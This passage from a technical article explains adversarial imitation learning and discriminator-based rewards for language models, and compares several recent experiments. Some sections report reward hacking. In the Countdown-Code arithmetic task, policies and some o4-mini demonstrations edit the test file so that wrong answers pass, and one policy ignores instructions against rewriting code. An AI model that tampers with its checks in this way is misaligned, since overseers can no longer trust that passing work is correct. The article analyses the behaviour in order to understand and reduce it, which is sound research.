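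This reasoning assumes a programming language in which operations such as negation are short, which seems reasonable. The tea and coffee explanations could still differ slightly in simplicity. If the minus signs add three bits to the program, a prior that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit favours tea over coffee by 8 to 1. But recording more drinks would not change those odds, and the same prior might favour the habit explanation over both.

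Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most of us would accept is more complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they were willing to pay for goods. A realistic account of those people would have to include the exact strength of this effect and why it seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Another study they cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, which suggests that such judgements add information that the behaviour doesn't contain. This part of the argument is a conjecture that is hard to test, because nobody has written down a complete realistic explanation of a person.

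Ordinary mistakes are easier to detect than an exactly reversed planner. If the coffee lover picks tea only because someone has swapped the labels on the two pots, an observer can correct the labels and see whether the person switches to coffee. This test assumes that people with correct beliefs usually choose what they want. A coffee lover whose planner reversed every choice would behave exactly like a tea lover in the test.

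### Acting without knowing the goal

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call *normative assumptions*, and propose looking for the smallest set that would be enough to infer goals from behaviour. Assuming that people usually choose what they prefer would rule out the mistaken coffee lover, but it would not settle harder cases, such as a smoker who says they want to quit. A less rigid approach is to start from a noisily rational planner and let a learning algorithm adjust it to fit the data. Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases in 2019 and, according to Skalse and Abate, met significant practical difficulties.

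Another response is to leave the reward uncertain and choose an action that is acceptable under every reward that remains possible. Suppose the café-goer's discount factor has fallen to 0.8 and a helper must choose the route without knowing which of the two rewards is correct. Whether the helper chooses the café or the walk straight to work, the person may lose 0.5 compared with the other route. Suppose the helper could also have the person carry a flask of coffee straight to work, and the person's past choices show this option to be worth 0.9. Its value is the same under both rewards because the route avoids the café, and the person loses at most 0.1 if the helper chooses it.

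This approach fails if the possible rewards include exact opposites. If a machine has to pour a drink for the tea drinker, either choice could lose 2.20. Choosing each drink with equal probability reduces the worst average loss to 1.10, the lowest any rule can achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. If every reward within fixed limits is possible, then every policy has some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible. Cautious choice therefore also needs prior assumptions, at least strong enough to exclude the reversed explanations.

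The remaining option is to settle for good behaviour in the environment that produced the data. If the behavioural model is right, any reward that fits the data is good enough there, including the wrong one for the café-goer. A policy trained against a discriminator to match people doesn't need a behavioural model, and it will pick tea nine times in ten whichever explanation is true.

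## Which differences the discriminator notices

A policy will copy someone who picks tea over coffee nine times in ten only if its discriminator can distinguish the two drinks. If the discriminator receives only a photograph of a closed paper cup, it outputs 0.5 for every drink, and a policy that always serves coffee gets the same reward as one that matches the person exactly. Real discriminators have less obvious limits, which come from the information their designers give them, the functions they can compute and the data they train on.

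### Distance relative to a set of discriminators

Consider a discriminator for bug fixes that receives only the number of tokens a fix changes:

| | Changes 3 tokens | Changes 12 tokens | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| Policy | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Its best output is 0.5 for every fix, so nothing in the reward favours a fix that works.

Such a discriminator can even miss differences in length. Suppose it is a logistic regression, which multiplies the length by a weight, adds a constant and converts the result to a probability. Its best output is 0.5 whenever human and policy answers have the same average length. If people write answers of 10 or 30 tokens equally often, it can't distinguish them from the answers of a policy that always writes 20. Adding the squared length as an input lets it detect that policy, because the average square is 500 for people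 and 400 for the policy. But it still can't detect a policy that writes 15 tokens 80% of the time and 40 tokens the other 20%, which also has an average of 20 and an average square of 500.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, define distance relative to a set $\mathcal F$ of discriminators. With the usual logarithms, it is

$$d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)=\max_{D\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[\log D(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[\log(1-D(y))]+2\log 2.$$

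This distance is the best value any discriminator in $\mathcal F$ can achieve on the usual training objective, shifted so that always answering 0.5 scores zero. If $\mathcal F$ contains every possible function, the distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to a constant factor. If $\mathcal F$ contains only functions of length, the distance between the people and the policy in the table is zero.

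Arora and colleagues also proved a limit on the differences a discriminator with $p$ parameters can detect. Suppose a policy has memorised $m$ human outputs and repeats them at random. Once $m$ reaches roughly $p/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the distance between this policy and the full range of human work will probably be at most $\varepsilon$ as measured by any network of that size. (The proof needs a version of the logarithm that can't fall to minus infinity.) For a discriminator with 1,000 parameters and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, about 100,000 memorised outputs would be enough, however many different things people might write. This is because there are only so many substantially different networks of a given size, so a large enough sample gives nearly the right average for all of them at once.

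Giving the discriminator more human outputs doesn't help, because its size limits what it can detect. Arora and colleagues report that a follow-up study confirmed this lack of diversity in experiments. They also suggest that if human vision works like a network of moderate size, generated images could look real to people even though the generator has not learned the true distribution. *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes exceptions where a small distance does guarantee similar distributions, because some generator can reproduce the data exactly and the discriminators suit that generator.

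### Memorising the demonstrations

A larger discriminator can detect more differences, but one with no size limit could memorise every demonstration and label everything else machine-made, including new work by the same people. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) describes how the set of discriminators has to be rich enough to separate different distributions but small enough for results on a sample to hold for new data.

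Language-model discriminators have far too few training examples for their size for theory to rule out memorisation. For bug fixing, Damani and colleagues started their discriminator from a model with 7 billion parameters and had 22,000 human fixes. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the formula above would require hundreds of billions of fixes. The theorem therefore leaves open whether their discriminator memorised the fixes.

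Robot experiments show memorisation in practice. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms on 100 demonstrations per task, recorded by people using a hand controller. The discriminator's input was camera images. In one task the arm had to lift a red cube, and the standard method failed when the researchers added two irrelevant blocks. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations, so it could tell them from the robot's episodes without using the arm's movements. It also misclassified 25 demonstrations held back from training as the robot's. The arm learned much better when its training episodes started from the demonstrations' block positions.

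Żołna and colleagues argue that this problem gets worse as the policy improves. Early in training, clumsy movements distinguish the robot from the person. Once the arm moves well, only irrelevant cues are left, and the reward stops being informative. Bou and colleagues expect the opposite for language models. They think the discriminator will move on to deeper features.

Both accounts may be right. A language model can change the length, formatting and wording of its answers until those features no longer distinguish them from human answers, whereas a robot can't move the blocks before the episode starts or repaint its gripper, so the discriminator can always use those cues. In another test, Żołna and colleagues gave the demonstrator's gripper a different colour from the robot's, and the standard method got worse at lifting the cube, even with added safeguards.

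To fix this, they train the discriminator not to separate the first ten frames of each episode, when the arm has barely begun to move. Whenever it classifies at least half of these frames correctly, they reverse its training objective on them, which makes it unlearn whatever cue it was using. They also end the robot's training episodes early, so that successful lifts stay rare in the robot's data. A lifted cube then still indicates a human demonstration and earns a high reward. With the extra blocks present, early stopping alone gave a best score of about 30 out of 200 in the first 12 hours of training, and both measures together gave about 180.

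General-purpose regularisation can't replace the early-frame method, because the discriminator has to locate the red cube in order to reward lifting it, and that ability also lets it locate the other blocks. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) tries a different constraint, favouring features whose relationship to the label stays the same under different conditions. The early-frame method depends on the designers being right that nothing in those frames is worth imitating. If a skilled operator always placed the arm carefully before starting, the discriminator would learn to ignore that placement too.

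### Eight named features

Designers can also restrict the discriminator to a short list of properties. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) does this for chatbot replies with a method called PARED, which reduces each reply to eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, five numbers describing the mix of topics, and the length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. Once the model's replies match the data on the averages of all these quantities, the discriminator's best output is 0.5 for every reply. Like the length discriminator that missed the 15-or-40-token policy, it can't detect differences that leave those averages unchanged.

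GPT-5.1 wrote the main set of demonstrations, with instructions to answer either an adult or a child, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a second set. Despite the title, the experiments therefore test imitation of stronger language models rather than people.

Wiliński and colleagues trained one discriminator per audience to tell GPT-5.1's replies from those of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. They measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a random GPT-5.1 reply scores higher than a random GPT-OSS-20B reply. Chance is 0.5, and the discriminators reached 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. The discriminators then picked the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B replies to each prompt. Another model compared each pick with a random alternative, and the pick won only 58% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. For adults the figure was 54%, which is within the margin of error of chance.

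The gap arises because telling two models apart is a different task from ranking one model's answers. Wiliński and colleagues also found little variety among the 16 candidates, which left less to choose from. In one of their controls, GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of replies, one with the demonstration instructions and one without. The AUC for both audiences together was 0.68, compared with 0.88 in the original test. Much of the original separation therefore probably came from general differences between the two models, which don't help in choosing among replies from one of them.

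### When the discriminator stops learning

When a discriminator uses only a few features, it is easier to see how a policy exploits the reward. Wiliński and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the demonstrations, then fitted a discriminator and froze it. The discriminator gave positive weights to length and squared length. As an adult reply grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens, those two terms alone multiply the estimated odds that it is a demonstration by about ten, although length also interacts with other features.

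The policy's replies grew longer during training, while the demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. By the end, the frozen discriminator's AUC was 0.076, which means that it scored a random reply from the policy above a random demonstration about 92% of the time. It was rewarding length. In a matching run where the researchers kept refitting the discriminator, replies grew only from 553 to 648 tokens.

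Here is how often each version won against the original model, before any fine-tuning, in comparisons with a clear winner:

| Features | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Seven, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

These runs started from a fine-tuned model that won 79.0%, so training against the frozen eight-feature discriminator made it worse. Removing length from the eight features prevented nearly all of the damage without refitting. The same exploit did not appear when training started from the original model, so freezing a discriminator doesn't always lead to it.

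Refitting kept the discriminator close to chance, with an AUC of 0.54. But on a separate measure, the distance between the policy's and the demonstrations' eight-feature distributions roughly tripled during training. A discriminator this close to chance may be unable to use the differences that remain.

A far more capable frozen judge failed in a different way. Bou and colleagues asked a model to write a plausible research abstract without telling it the subject. The 5,000 reference abstracts were all medical or biomedical. In one version of the experiment, the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, compared a generated abstract with a real one, and the model earned a reward of 1 if Haiku mistook the generated one for the real one. Haiku's prompt stated that the real abstracts were medical and biomedical.

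The reward rose steadily, but the abstracts became increasingly alike. At the end, 125 of 128 were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, with different wording and invented measurements. A typical one reports exposing adult oysters to polyethylene particles for 28 days. Haiku also classified the abstracts by subject, using a separate prompt that excluded environmental toxicology from biomedicine. By that measure, the policy never reached the right field. Haiku could apply the distinction when prompted to, but it still chose oyster abstracts over real medical ones.

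In the other version, the judge was a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters that trained alongside the policy. It scored one abstract at a time, and its prompt didn't name the field. Nearly all of the policy's abstracts became biomedical. Their diversity fell at first and then recovered to about its starting level.

The formula for a perfect discriminator explains why continuing to train the discriminator can prevent this collapse. Suppose 1 in 1,000 reference abstracts is about oysters and microplastics, but 125 of 128 generated abstracts are. A discriminator that has adapted to the policy then gives an abstract on that subject a $D$ of about 0.001, however convincing it is. Haiku had no information about how often the policy wrote about the subject, so it could judge only whether each abstract looked real next to another one.

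The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. The two judges differed in their underlying model, in whether they compared pairs or scored single abstracts, and in whether they gave all-or-nothing rewards or probabilities. Haiku had also never trained on the reference abstracts. A cleaner test would train the Qwen judge, freeze a copy and compare the two. PARED's length experiment comes closer, since its frozen and refitted runs used the same features, starting policy and initial fitting procedure.

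### Choosing features is choosing part of the goal

Continued training helps only with differences that appear in the discriminator's input, and designers often want to leave some out. Damani and colleagues tested this on 25,000 well-rated stories posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. Another language model judged whether the policy's story was better than the human one. When the discriminator received whole stories, its reliance on length made training unstable, and the policy won fewer of these comparisons.

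A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, summarised every story before the discriminator received it. Each summary has five parts of at most three sentences each, so long and short stories produce summaries of similar size. With this change, training became steadier and the policy won more often.

Besides removing length, the summaries affect which features the discriminator can notice. The summary prompt covers plot holes, depth of character, emotional impact and originality, so the discriminator receives something like a critic's notes. If the policy's stories have more plot holes than people's, the discriminator can learn to penalise plot holes, which might have taken far more training to detect from raw text. It can't penalise features that the notes leave out. For example, in a story by Damani and colleagues' fine-tuned model, the hero takes a deep breath five times. A discriminator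 given the full text could learn that people repeat themselves less, but one given the summary can learn this only if the summary mentions the repetition.

Damani and colleagues describe the feature map as a way to add knowledge of the task, but it also adds a view of what matters. By asking for originality and not, say, historical accuracy, they chose which human qualities the reward would favour, and they could not have derived that choice from the stories alone.

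PARED gives some indication of how much of a reward can come from the features alone. Wiliński and colleagues compared it with a simpler reward, the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, which uses no demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of clear results that each trained model won against its original version:

| Starting point | PARED | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|---|
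| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 51.7% | 68.4% |
| Gemma 3-4B, fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 61.8% | 75.9% |

Learning feature weights from the demonstrations clearly helped in only one of the four cases. In the other three, the two scores did as well or better on their own. A single language model judged all of these comparisons, and it may share some preferences with the model that produced the scores. Even so, much of the improvement probably came from the choice to measure helpfulness and harmlessness, which the researchers made before collecting any demonstrations.

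Bou and colleagues made a similar choice in an arithmetic task, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model submits its answer in one file and can edit the file that tests it. Their judge saw only the arithmetic expression and a note of whether the test file had changed, which removed differences in code formatting and made cheating easy to detect. The judge's prompt also listed the rules for a valid solution. The policy rarely tampered with the test file, but the designers had known in advance that tampering was possible and mattered. If the judge had seen only the expression, a tampered submission would have earned the same reward as an honest one.

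## Experiments that withhold the true goal

To find out what a discriminator reward teaches, researchers can use tasks whose solutions a program can check, such as bug fixes, multiplication and arithmetic puzzles. They can reward the policy only for resembling the demonstrations, then run the check to see whether it has also learned to produce correct solutions. Two studies from 2026 did this and got opposite results.

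### Small edits that leave the bug in

Damani and colleagues ran the experiment on their contest programs and kept 500 of them for evaluation. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model with 7 billion parameters, and the discriminator started as a copy of it with a classifier on top. They measured whether each fix passed all its tests and how many tokens it inserted or deleted.

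Training on the discriminator reward alone taught the policy to make small edits, much as people do, but did not raise its accuracy. With training on the tests alone, the policy fixed more programs but tended to rewrite them from scratch, despite instructions in its prompt not to. When the reward was the product of the two signals, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, matching training on the tests alone, and edits stayed about as small as people's.

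Damani and colleagues explain that a demonstration directly shows the size of an edit but only implies its correctness. To reward correctness, the discriminator would have to work out from the code whether a program solves the problem, in one pass and without writing out any reasoning. If it had learned to do this, its reward would have acted as a verifier and accuracy would have risen.

### Multiplying by a verifier

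The combined method is called VARL. The reward is $D$ if an output passes the check and zero otherwise, so the verifier determines which outputs can be rewarded, and the discriminator influences how often the policy produces each of them. For the question that people answer 60/30/10, the best policy under this reward is the error-free one that answers A two thirds of the time and B one third.

Adding the two signals seems just as natural, but it has a weakness when the verifier is easy to cheat. Here are both versions for three outputs, with illustrative values of $D$:

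| Output | $D$ | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheat that passes the check but that the discriminator recognises | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Failed attempt that resembles the demonstrations | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the rewards are added, a cheat that the discriminator recognises still earns more than an honest failure, but if they are multiplied, it earns nothing. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, this choice made little difference on bug fixing but a large difference on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task in which a model can edit the file that tests its answers.

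One Countdown-Code puzzle gives the numbers 2, 29 and 54 and the target 56. An honest solution is (54/2) + 29. A cheating model changes the test file so that a wrong expression passes. The training verifier ran the submitted solution against the submitted test file, so cheating earned full marks. A separate check, not used in training, measured true accuracy against the original file.

OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini wrote the demonstrations and cheated in 10% of them. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on these demonstrations, then continued training it with different rewards. When the verifier was the only reward, the model stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test file instead. It cheated in more than 96% of cases, both without a penalty for drifting from its fine-tuned version and with either of the two penalty strengths they tried. They suggest that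 the penalty failed because it works token by token, and a cheating submission can share most of its tokens with an honest one.

With VARL, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and the policy cheated 1% of the time. Cheating increased briefly around the thirtieth training step, then fell back. With the discriminator alone, the policy cheated little but hardly improved at the puzzles. As in bug fixing, it learned to imitate the demonstrations' appearance without learning to solve the problem.

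The third task was writing stories, which no program can check, so a language model's preference replaced the verifier. During training, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compared the policy's story with one written by a person. GPT-5.5 made the final comparisons, using a different prompt. VARL raised the policy's win rate from 2% to 22%. The discriminator alone, which worked from short summaries of the stories, raised it only marginally.

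Training on the judge's preference alone produced stories that won slightly more often than VARL's but were less varied. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human-written stories, and 30% were overwritten, which almost never happened with the other methods. The story task is weaker evidence about a hidden goal than the other two tasks because its measure of success is a model's preference.

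### Correct answers from the discriminator alone

Bou and colleagues trained without a verifier and still got correct answers. They tested their method, RAL, on multiplying four-digit numbers, on Countdown-Code, and on deriving a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text notation for molecules. Ethanol, for example, is `CCO` in SMILES and its formula is C2H6O, so the model has to infer the six hydrogens that `CCO` leaves out.

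The table gives results on 800 held-out problems per task. Sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reference answers | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |
| Verifier alone | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |
| Verifier × discriminator of the policy's size | 92.5% | 85.4% | 77.6% |
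| Discriminator alone, of the policy's size | 86.1% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| Discriminator alone, larger | 94.9% (4B) | 87.8% (32B) | 81.6% (32B) |

On multiplication and Countdown-Code, the larger discriminator's lead over the verifier is within the margin of error. On chemical formulae it is well outside.

Some details of the comparison favour the discriminator. Bou and colleagues trained longer with it than with the verifier, and they reported each method's best score on the evaluation problems, which helps a method whose accuracy fluctuates. The Countdown-Code column gives an average reward, and that task's verifier reward gave 0.2 for a well-formed wrong answer, so the percentages may overstate how many puzzles the policies solved. These details make it doubtful that a discriminator is better than a verifier, but they don't undermine the finding that it can come close to one.

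### Why matching can amount to being right

The perfect-discriminator formula explains how this is possible. Every reference answer in these three tasks was correct. A multiplication has only one correct answer, so its probability among the references is 1. If the policy gives that answer with probability $a$, then

$$D^*(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+a}, \qquad D^*(\text{wrong}) = 0.$$

The reward is a verifier's reward multiplied by a number that shrinks as the policy improves. A correct answer receives 0.91 when the policy is right 10% of the time and 0.52 when it is right 94% of the time. A wrong answer always receives zero.

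Even the shrinking makes no difference here, because Bou and colleagues' reinforcement learning algorithm cancels any common scale in the rewards. The policy attempts each problem eight times, and the algorithm subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. A perfect discriminator would therefore push the policy in exactly the same direction as a verifier. With the 60/30/10 question, the reward began to favour mistakes once the policy made fewer of them than people did. That can't happen when the references contain no mistakes.

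By the same reasoning, a perfect discriminator could only equal the verifier, so any real advantage must come from longer training or from the discriminator's imperfections. Imperfections can help, for example, when all eight attempts at a formula are wrong. A verifier gives each of them zero, so the policy learns nothing from the problem. A discriminator that can't identify the right formula with certainty may score C2H5O, which is one hydrogen short, above C9H2. Bou and colleagues found that their discriminators' scores tended to fall as errors grew, and that this tendency was stronger in larger discriminators. On chemical formulae, where the policy started from a lower accuracy, far more groups of attempts contained differences in reward under the discriminator than under the verifier.

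A discriminator can also be useful without being able to do the task. The product of 4,837 and 7,219 must end in 3 and be close to 35 million, and both are much easier to check than the full answer. If a discriminator learns only to check the last digit, the policy learns to get that digit right, and the discriminator then has to find another way to tell the policy's answers from the human data. This is the simplest form of the curriculum that Bou and colleagues propose.

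The disagreement with the bug-fixing result, however, must come from what the actual discriminators learned, because correct references cannot explain it. If the human fixes all pass their tests, a perfect discriminator would give every failing program zero in that experiment too.

### Why the results differ

Discriminator size is part of the explanation. Damani and colleagues used discriminators the same size as the policy, and in Bou and colleagues' experiments larger discriminators gave better results on every task. On Countdown-Code, policies trained against smaller discriminators stopped improving or got worse. But small discriminators don't always fail, since one the same size as the policy brought accuracy to 86.1% on multiplication.

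Training length differed far more. Damani and colleagues went through their data once, which at 128 problems per step is about 170 steps for bug fixing and 120 for Countdown-Code. The first 20 steps trained only the discriminator. Bou and colleagues planned 3,000 steps for multiplication, 10,000 for Countdown-Code and 15,000 for chemical formulae. Their largest Countdown-Code discriminator needed about 4,000 steps to overtake the verifier, so 170 steps may have been too few for a discriminator to learn to recognise working programs.

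Long training also repeats problems, about 19 times each for the multiplication policy, which trained for 3,000 steps on a set of 20,000. The discriminator may therefore have trained on the same reference answer many times. It could have memorised the answers and checked the policy's output against them. Larger models memorise more easily, so memorisation might also explain some of the effect of size. In a single pass through the data, a discriminator mostly scores answers to problems whose references it has not yet trained on, so it has to judge them some other way.

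The policy's skill is real whether the discriminator learned to judge answers or only memorised the correct ones, because the evaluation used new problems. But a discriminator that had only memorised answers would be useless as a recovered reward for problems it hadn't seen. Testing the saved discriminator on right and wrong answers to new problems would show which it had done.

The tasks also differ in how much room their outputs leave for style. The answer to a multiplication problem is a string of digits, so once its length is plausible, little except correctness can distinguish it from a reference answer. Bug fixes also vary in variable names, spacing and edit size, and any of these may distinguish a model's work from people's more easily than correctness does.

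In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) show how much stylistic cues can matter. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with human-written solutions. When the discriminator learned to distinguish the human solutions from the policy's, the policy reached 31% accuracy. They then changed the labels so that a policy solution counted as a positive example whenever its final answer matched the human one. Accuracy rose to 56%, and the correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. Because both the positive and negative examples now included the policy's own writing, its style was a much poorer guide to the label.

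In some tasks, Bou and colleagues left the true goal out of the reward but included it in the discriminator's instructions. The Countdown-Code prompt gave the rules, and the multiplication prompt described the references as exact products. For chemical formulae, the prompt called the references only "reference" answers, and training worked there too, so such hints aren't always necessary.

Countdown-Code comes closest to a direct comparison, because both groups trained on it with a discriminator of the policy's own size and no verifier. One policy hardly improved, while the other reached 71.8%. The set-ups still differed in several ways:

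| | Little improvement | 71.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5, 3B | Qwen3, 1.7B |
| Demonstrations | o4-mini, 10% cheating | GPT-5.5, all checked |
| Discriminator's input | Both complete files | The expression and whether the test file changed |
| Planned training steps | About 120 | 10,000 |

Training length is probably the most important of these differences, but the two results alone can't confirm this. Repeating the bug-fixing experiment with a larger discriminator and thousands of steps would be a good test. If accuracy still didn't rise, it would probably be because a whole program is hard to judge without running it or reasoning about it.

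### The missing reasoning in fine-tuning

In Bou and colleagues' table, training with the discriminator reward reaches 94.9% on multiplication and supervised fine-tuning reaches 0.5%, but much of this gap may have nothing to do with the reward. The references contain final answers and no reasoning, so the fine-tuned model learned to write a seven- or eight-digit answer immediately. It was also evaluated with reasoning turned off, while the policies trained by reinforcement learning could work through the multiplication before answering.

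On chemical formulae, where written reasoning matters less, the fine-tuned model got 94.5% right, far more than any of the policies trained by reinforcement learning. A model can apparently learn to count a molecule's atoms without writing out the steps. The experiments therefore show that a discriminator lets a model learn to reason when the reference answers contain no reasoning to copy, but not that it is a better way to learn from reference answers in general.

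To give the fine-tuned model some reasoning to learn from, Cai and colleagues had the starting model write a rationale for each expert answer, then fine-tuned it on the rationales and answers together. This lowered accuracy from 40.7% to 12.5% on one set of arithmetic puzzles, but raised it from 42.3% to 48.6% for a larger model on general mathematics. Their adversarial method did better on both, so its advantage on these tasks doesn't come only from letting the model write out reasoning. But a weak model wrote the rationales, and good ones might have narrowed the gap.

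### Comparing answers side by side

Cai and colleagues tested an adversarial method called RARO. Like RAL, it needs only questions and expert answers, but its critic compares the expert's answer with the policy's and can declare a tie. One language model serves as both the policy and the critic, and it writes out its reasoning in both roles.

On the mathematics tasks, the critic earns a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0.55 for calling a tie and 0 for choosing wrongly, so it should call a tie unless it is more than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. If the policy has given the same answer as the expert, the critic can only guess, which earns 0.5 on average, so it does better to call a tie. The policy earns 0.6 for a tie and 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. When a question has only one correct answer, giving that answer earns the policy 0.6, provided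 the critic acts sensibly. A wrong answer earns that much or more only if the critic is unsure or mistaken.

The critic can easily check whether two answers agree, but when they differ it must work out which is right. Cai and colleagues found that when the critic did not write out its reasoning, it always called a tie, so the policy had nothing to learn from.

They tested RARO on puzzles that combine four numbers to make 24 and on DeepMath, a collection of varied mathematics problems. GPT-5 wrote the solutions to the puzzles, and the researchers discarded any puzzle it couldn't solve. These are the accuracies:

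| Task and policy size | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24, 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

RARO came close to training with the verifier on the puzzles, where checking an expression is much easier than finding one. It fell further short on DeepMath, where checking an answer often means solving the problem. This fits the idea that the method is limited mainly by how well the discriminator can judge correctness. The method also worked on poetry, which has no objective standard. GPT-5 judged the 7B policy's poems better than people's in 25.0% of comparisons, against 5.9% for fine-tuning, though training was less stable.

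The critic was also useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the 7B policy write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and used the critic to pick one through a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. Although the critic was trained to compare an expert's answer with the policy's, it could also identify the better of two answers from the policy.

Fanconi and colleagues' method, R-AIRL, requires the expert's reasoning as well as the answer. It labels the policy's attempts by whether their final answers agree with the expert's. It also uses deliberately corrupted copies of the expert's reasoning as negative examples, so that the discriminator can't treat an expert's style as a sign of quality. They tested three models on school mathematics, medical questions and a broad set of difficult exam questions. The best version of R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven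 of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but trailed training with a verifier in all nine, by between one and five percentage points. For a 7B model on school mathematics, supervised fine-tuning reached 70.1%, R-AIRL 85.8% and training with a verifier 89.0%.

R-AIRL gives better evidence of a reusable reward than the multiplication results do. Choosing the solution with the highest reward out of 16 beat a random choice in 26 of 27 tests. Reward models also helped to choose among solutions from a different model, including on subjects they had not trained on. When the researchers planted a single error in a correct school mathematics solution, the sharpest drop in reward often came at or near the error. But the training labels depended on whether a solution's answer agreed with the expert's, which is close to using an answer key. The results therefore don't show that training the reward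 model to tell expert work from the model's own would have been enough.

GAD, the 2025 method that Ye, Dong and colleagues used to train a smaller model on GPT-5-Chat's replies, differs from these experiments because its purpose is to reproduce the stronger model's replies. Even complete success would not show that a discriminator can recover a goal that the replies only imply. In later papers, Damani and colleagues group GAD with methods that replace the verifier, while Fanconi and colleagues list an outcome verifier among its requirements.

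### When one demonstration in ten cheats

When all the references are correct, it is impossible to tell whether a policy has learned to be right or only to match the references. Including a known share of bad references would make it possible to tell. Damani and colleagues' Countdown-Code demonstrations, 10% of which are cheats, come close to such a test.

Suppose the cheating demonstrations are spread evenly over the puzzles, all other demonstrations are correct, and the discriminator is perfect except that it can't distinguish the policy's cheats from o4-mini's. A policy trained with the discriminator alone should then cheat 10% of the time. If it is trained with the verifier alone, it should always cheat, because cheating always passes and honest attempts sometimes fail.

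VARL's prediction takes a short calculation. Let $h$ be the share of cheats among the policy's submissions that pass. The discriminator trains only on those, so

$$D^*(\text{cheat})=\frac{0.1}{0.1+h}, \qquad D^*(\text{honest})=\frac{0.9}{0.9+(1-h)}.$$

A cheat always passes. Suppose an honest attempt passes 60% of the time, which is roughly what the final policy achieved. The policy has no reason to change once both kinds of attempt earn the same on average:

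$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+h}=0.6\times\frac{0.9}{1.9-h}.$$

This gives $h\approx0.21$, which means that the policy cheats in about 14% of all its attempts.

| Reward | Predicted cheating | Measured cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 100% | Above 96% |
| Discriminator alone | 10% | Little |
| VARL | 14% | 1% |

The verifier's result fits the prediction, but VARL's is far below it. At a cheating rate of 1%, a perfect discriminator would give a cheat a reward of about 0.86 and an honest attempt only 0.29 on average, so the policy should have begun to cheat more. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that an output came from the policy. That can explain why cheating didn't become dominant, but not why it fell to a tenth of the rate in the demonstrations.

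There are several possible reasons. The policy's cheats may have looked different from o4-mini's, for instance by replacing the whole test instead of changing one line, in which case even a perfect discriminator would score them low. The discriminator also trained on stored earlier outputs, which would have included cheats from around the thirtieth step, and these could have kept the score for cheating low after the policy had mostly stopped. Training was short, and a policy that rarely cheats has few chances to learn that cheating is rewarded. Finally, the published rate is the difference between the score on the submitted test and the score on the original one, so it omits submissions that changed the test file but also solved the puzzle.

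The low rate is encouraging for anyone using VARL, but relying on it would be risky. If the gap came from the store of old outputs or the short run, longer training could bring the cheating back. Damani and colleagues caution that the method won't always prevent cheating, and they expect it to help when the demonstrations contain the desired behaviour.

A cleaner test could use multiplication: replace 30% of the reference products with wrong ones, train the policy on the discriminator's reward alone, and measure its accuracy on new problems. If the discriminator can detect the planted errors, accuracy should in theory settle near 70%, although the same policy reached 94.9% with correct references. Accuracy well above 70% would mean that the discriminator was missing the errors or treating them as noise, and that the policy was more accurate than the answers it was trained to match.

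## Human errors and untruths carried over by matching

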